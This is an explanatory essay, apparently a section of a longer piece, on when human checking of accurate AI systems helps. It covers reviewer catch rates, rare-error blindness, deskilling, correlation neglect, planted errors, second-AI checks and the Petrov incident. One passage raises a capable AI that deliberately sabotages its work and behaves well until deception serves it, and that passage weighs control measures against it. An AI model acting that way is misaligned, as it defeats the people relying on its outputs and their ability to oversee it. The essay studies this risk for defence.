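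When an AI makes fewer errors, those that remain may be harder for a person to catch. A face recognition program scores how alike two photographs are and reports a match if the score is above a threshold, so a stricter threshold produces fewer false matches. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition*, collected false matches from four commercial programs and asked 801 untrained volunteers whether each pair showed the same person. Some false matches came from a lenient setting, which matches roughly one in 1,000 to 10,000 pairs of photographs of different people, and others came from a strict setting, which matches 100 times fewer. The volunteers accepted 8.5% of the false matches from the lenient setting and 21% of those from the strict one.

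The strict setting is still much safer. Reviewers missed false matches about 2.5 times as often, but there were 100 times fewer of them, so about 40 times fewer would get past both the program and the reviewer. However, the reviewer adds less on this setting and may do more harm. The researchers had chosen difficult true matches, and the volunteers rejected a third of them. If one reported match in 1,000 were false, a reviewer with these error rates would be 79% likely to catch it but would reject about 330 true ones. On the strict setting, the share of false matches that reviewers missed also varied nearly twofold among four programs of comparable accuracy, so a buyer who plans to have people check the results should test how often they miss a program's errors, as well as its accuracy.

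People also miss rare things more often than common ones. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target. When they cut the share of images containing one from 50% to 1%, the share of targets missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Radiologists and airport security staff show the same effect. Breast cancer is rarer than Wolfe's targets, at three or four cases per 1,000 women screened in North America (*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*), and the errors of an AI that is wrong on 0.1% of cases are rarer still. In a game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

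Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that people miss far fewer of them if they can correct their answers, which suggests that many misses are hasty responses. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses to drifting attention. The remedy depends on the cause, since a button for correcting answers would not help much if the checker's mind had wandered. These experiments also used targets that people could describe in advance. An AI may make a kind of error the checker has never seen, which should be harder to notice.

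Trusting the AI more may also make people check less carefully. *Counting the Bandages* tested an AI reviewer that had been led to overrate the model whose drafts it was checking. The reviewer spent 21 fewer minutes on each draft, in the units of time the researchers gave it, but let through errors that took 135 minutes to deal with later. The reviewer was a single AI model, not a person, but people who trust an accurate AI have the same reason to save effort.

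### Whether skill fades

Checkers may lose the skill they need if they stop doing the work themselves. The best-known evidence, reviewed by Zhou (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, is a study by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues of doctors who had begun using an AI that points out growths in the bowel. The researchers compared examinations done without the AI before and after four Polish centres introduced it for routine use. Sánchez reports that 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The two periods lasted three months each, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the drop.

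A later Norwegian trial found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of the AI. The six experienced doctors found a growth at least 5 millimetres across in 28.3% of examinations before using the AI and 27.2% after losing it. The seven less experienced doctors found more growths while using it, but after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, they did no better or worse without it than at the start.

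The two results conflict less than they appear to, because the Norwegian margin of error for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, which is close to the Polish result. The evidence so far is too limited to show that using AI for a few months makes doctors worse, and neither study provides much evidence about people who have relied on AI for years or who never learned to work without it.

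### A model in which automation eventually wins

A checker usually sees the AI's answer and combines it with her own view. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models what happens to this arrangement as the AI improves. In the model, a person and an AI estimate the same unknown quantity from clues that are all equally informative. The person has h clues and the AI has a, and a share λ of the AI's clues are also among the person's. What everyone knows beforehand is worth b clues.

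The person gives each estimate the weight it would deserve if the two were independent. Because some clues are behind both estimates, she counts those clues twice. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. The average squared errors are then proportional to

- 1/(b + h) for the person alone
- 1/(b + a) for the AI alone
- 1/T + 2λa/T² for the person using the AI, where T = b + h + a

Suppose the person has five clues, b is also five, and the AI shares 40% of its clues with her. The table sets her error when she works alone at 100.

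| AI's clues | Clues they share | AI alone | Person using the AI | Best possible combination of the two estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 100 | 84 | 82 |
| 10 | 4 | 67 | 70 | 65 |

When the AI has five clues, the person and the AI do better together than either does alone, even though she counts two clues twice. When it has ten, she has only one clue it lacks, and her double counting does more harm than that clue does good. The AI does better alone once it has about nine clues. Amin and colleagues prove that such a point always exists if people keep double counting. If the person instead combines the two estimates in the best way, she never does worse than the AI alone, however good it becomes. When the overlap is large (above 75% in this example), the person using the AI is never the best option, because once the AI is good enough to help her, it already does better alone than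 with her.

People in this model always mix in their own estimate, and success is measured only by average squared error. A checker who accepts the AI's answer unless she sees something clearly wrong would behave differently and be more useful against rare disasters. The model does show why she gains so little from repeating what the AI already knows. Amin and colleagues recommend training AI systems to predict what people miss.

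Byun and Wilder reach a related conclusion about people who don't know exactly how good an AI's information is. Such a person can always combine her judgment with the AI's in a way that is sure to help if their errors tend to go in opposite directions. But Byun and Wilder found that in practice the errors tend to go the same way. A sure gain then requires her own judgment to be weak enough, in which case she is close to handing the decision to the AI.

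### Reasons to keep people involved anyway

Jain and colleagues give three reasons to expect that people will still be needed when AI is better than people at rating other AI systems. One is that people may keep some abilities that AI lacks, or be harder to fool, so that an attack designed for one would fail against the other. This is a claim about the catch rate, and it is only as strong as the evidence for the particular task. Shi and colleagues provide some support for it with their finding that a model's errors overlap less with people's errors than with another model's.

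They also argue that AI cannot work out what people want in completely new situations without asking them, and they describe human preferences as an area where people are more accurate by definition. That is a good reason to ask patients which treatment they prefer, but it doesn't help a doctor decide whether to override an AI's reading of an X-ray.

Their remaining reason is that a capable AI might deliberately sabotage its work. A good record would be weak evidence against this, because an AI that meant to deceive its users could behave well until an error served its purpose. People can sabotage work too, but institutions have long experience of guarding against that. The risk justifies some protection that doesn't depend on the AI's honesty. A person reading its answers provides little protection if the AI can make a wrong answer look right, so controls on what the AI can do may work better.

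### Judging before seeing the answer

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists ways to make oversight more than a formality, including having people record their own judgment before they see the AI's recommendation and auditing a sample of the cases where they agreed with it for rubber-stamping. An independent judgment can be very informative even from a less accurate source. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one has reported and it flags a patient, the patient has a 6.5% chance of being ill. If both flag the patient independently, the chance is 83.1%.

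In the running example, the AI errs on 1% of the 100,000 cases and the human on 5%. If they answer yes-or-no questions and err independently, they disagree on 5,900 cases, which include 950 of the AI's 1,000 errors. The human check therefore narrows the search for 95% of the AI's errors to about 6% of the cases. Someone still has to settle the disagreements, because the AI is right in 4,950 of them. If the human also makes half of the AI's errors, only the other 500 show up as disagreements.

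Asking for a first judgment means a person has to do the whole task for every case, so it makes sense for a small number of important decisions or for cases that a warning signal has picked out. People may not stand by their first judgment. In the art and dermatology experiments, people gave up correct first answers after wrong advice. The organisation should therefore record the first answer and send disagreements to someone else. Shi and colleagues recommend testing the approach on cases where the AI is confidently wrong.

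### A power only to pause

A checker who can stop an AI's decision but not replace it does less damage when she is wrong, because W in the formula becomes the harm from a delay. In the example with an error rate of 0.1%, she stops 20 wrong answers and 999 right ones. If a delay is a fiftieth as bad as a wrong override, she breaks even when a missed error is about as bad as a wrong override, instead of 50 times as bad.

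Letting the checker pause a case rather than override the AI works only if waiting is safe and something better than the checker's opinion then settles the case, such as another scan or a phone call to the patient. If the case goes to a committee that is less accurate than the AI, the committee will still sometimes override the AI when it was right. Some systems can't pause safely. A self-driving car that stops on a freeway because a passenger is nervous may cause a crash.

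### Planted errors

Airports in many countries insert images of fake weapons into X-rays of real luggage and tell the screener immediately when she finds one. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this makes people better at finding real targets. The 102 students in the study looked for a letter T among Ls, and only 10% of the 250 real displays had a T. Students also saw either 50 extra displays that all had a T, scattered among the real ones, or a burst of 50 extra displays, half of them with a T. In both cases they learned immediately whether each extra display had a T.

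The students found more of the real targets with either arrangement and gave false alarms on fewer than 2.2% of displays. A later experiment, with two kinds of target, showed that the benefit depended on how often the planted targets matched the real ones. Becker and colleagues concluded that planting works because people come to think the target is more common and look for its features. This means that planting errors in an AI's output will mainly help people catch the kinds of error that someone already knows about. Planted errors would probably not have helped radiologists notice that the software was missing collapsed lungs in patients without chest drains.

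Planting might also raise the false-override rate. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people find rare targets. The only one that worked was adding bursts of frequent targets with feedback, and it increased false alarms. When the AI is right 99.9% of the time, raising the false-override rate from 1% to 2% adds almost 1,000 errors per 100,000 cases. If planting also doubled a catch rate of 20%, the ratio needed would still be about 50.

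A more dependable use of planted errors is to measure the checker. If an organisation plants 100 errors and she corrects 20, it can estimate k, which would otherwise require knowing all the AI's real errors. It can estimate f from cases whose answers it has confirmed. With both rates, it can use the formula to work out whether her check helps instead of assuming that it does. However, this method may overestimate k if planted errors are easier to see than real ones.

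### A second AI

A second AI can check every answer without getting bored, usually at a low price, but it tends to make the same errors as the first. Shi and colleagues calculated how accurate a perfect rule for choosing between two sources would be on their test questions. It would score 74.9% with Sonnet and Gemini, and 78.1% to 79.1% with either model and a human committee.

*Counting the Bandages* describes an AI reviewer that checked every line of 20 drafts by another AI and corrected nothing. With the reviewer, the work cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long. The review still had some value as an audit. The researchers calculated that 140 clean documents, if they were independent, would show with 95% confidence that the error rate was below 2.1%.

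A second AI may be most useful for showing people which cases to check. It can do this without being more accurate than the first, as long as some of its errors are on different cases. If two models each err on 1% of yes-or-no questions and share 60% of their errors, they disagree on 0.8% of cases. These disagreements include 40% of the first model's errors, but not the 60% that both models make. When the models disagree, each is equally likely to be right, so a person who is right more than half the time on those cases improves the result.

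### Petrov's false alarm

Stanislav Petrov is the standard example of a person who was right to override a machine. On 26 September 1983 he was the duty officer at a Soviet command centre near Moscow when the satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, he knew the system was new, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Investigators later concluded that the warnings were caused by sunlight reflected from high clouds.

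A warning system for rare attacks can be right on almost every night and still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. Suppose a real attack comes on one night in 100,000, the system never misses one, and it gives a false alarm on one night in 1,000. It is right on 99.9% of nights, but about 100 of every 101 alarms are false. An officer who deferred to an alarm because of the system's accuracy would be using the wrong figure, since only about 1% of alarms are real.

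Petrov succeeded in one attempt out of one, which is weak evidence of how often officers in his position would catch a false alarm. An officer with a 5% catch rate would succeed on his first attempt one time in 20, so we can be 95% confident only that the rate is at least 5%. Even this overstates the evidence, because people tell the story because he succeeded. If he had reported the alarm as real and his leaders had launched, there might have been few people left to study the mistake. We also have no evidence of how often he would have dismissed a real attack, because he never faced one.

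But when nearly all alarms are false, a check can be valuable even if the checker is bad at it. Suppose the checker catches 5% of false alarms and would dismiss every real one. With 100 false alarms for each real attack, the check is worthwhile under the formula if acting on a false alarm is more than about a fifth as bad as dismissing a real one. A launch in response to a false alarm could start a nuclear war. Dismissing a real warning would also be terrible, because the country could lose its chance to respond, but the attack would already be on its way. If false alarms were as rare as attacks, acting on one would have to be more than 20 times as bad as dismissing a real alarm, and the case for such a poor checker would be much weaker.

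Petrov's case therefore supports checking an AI's rare recommendations to do something drastic and irreversible. Anyone can recognise such a recommendation without judging whether it is right, so the recommendation itself can trigger the check. In the numerical example, officers would have to judge alarms on about 101 nights in 100,000, few enough for a government to pay for several independent sensors and for more than one person to look at each alarm. Petrov's case does not support routinely overriding an accurate AI's ordinary answers, where most of the answers are right and the checker has no independent evidence like his ground radar.
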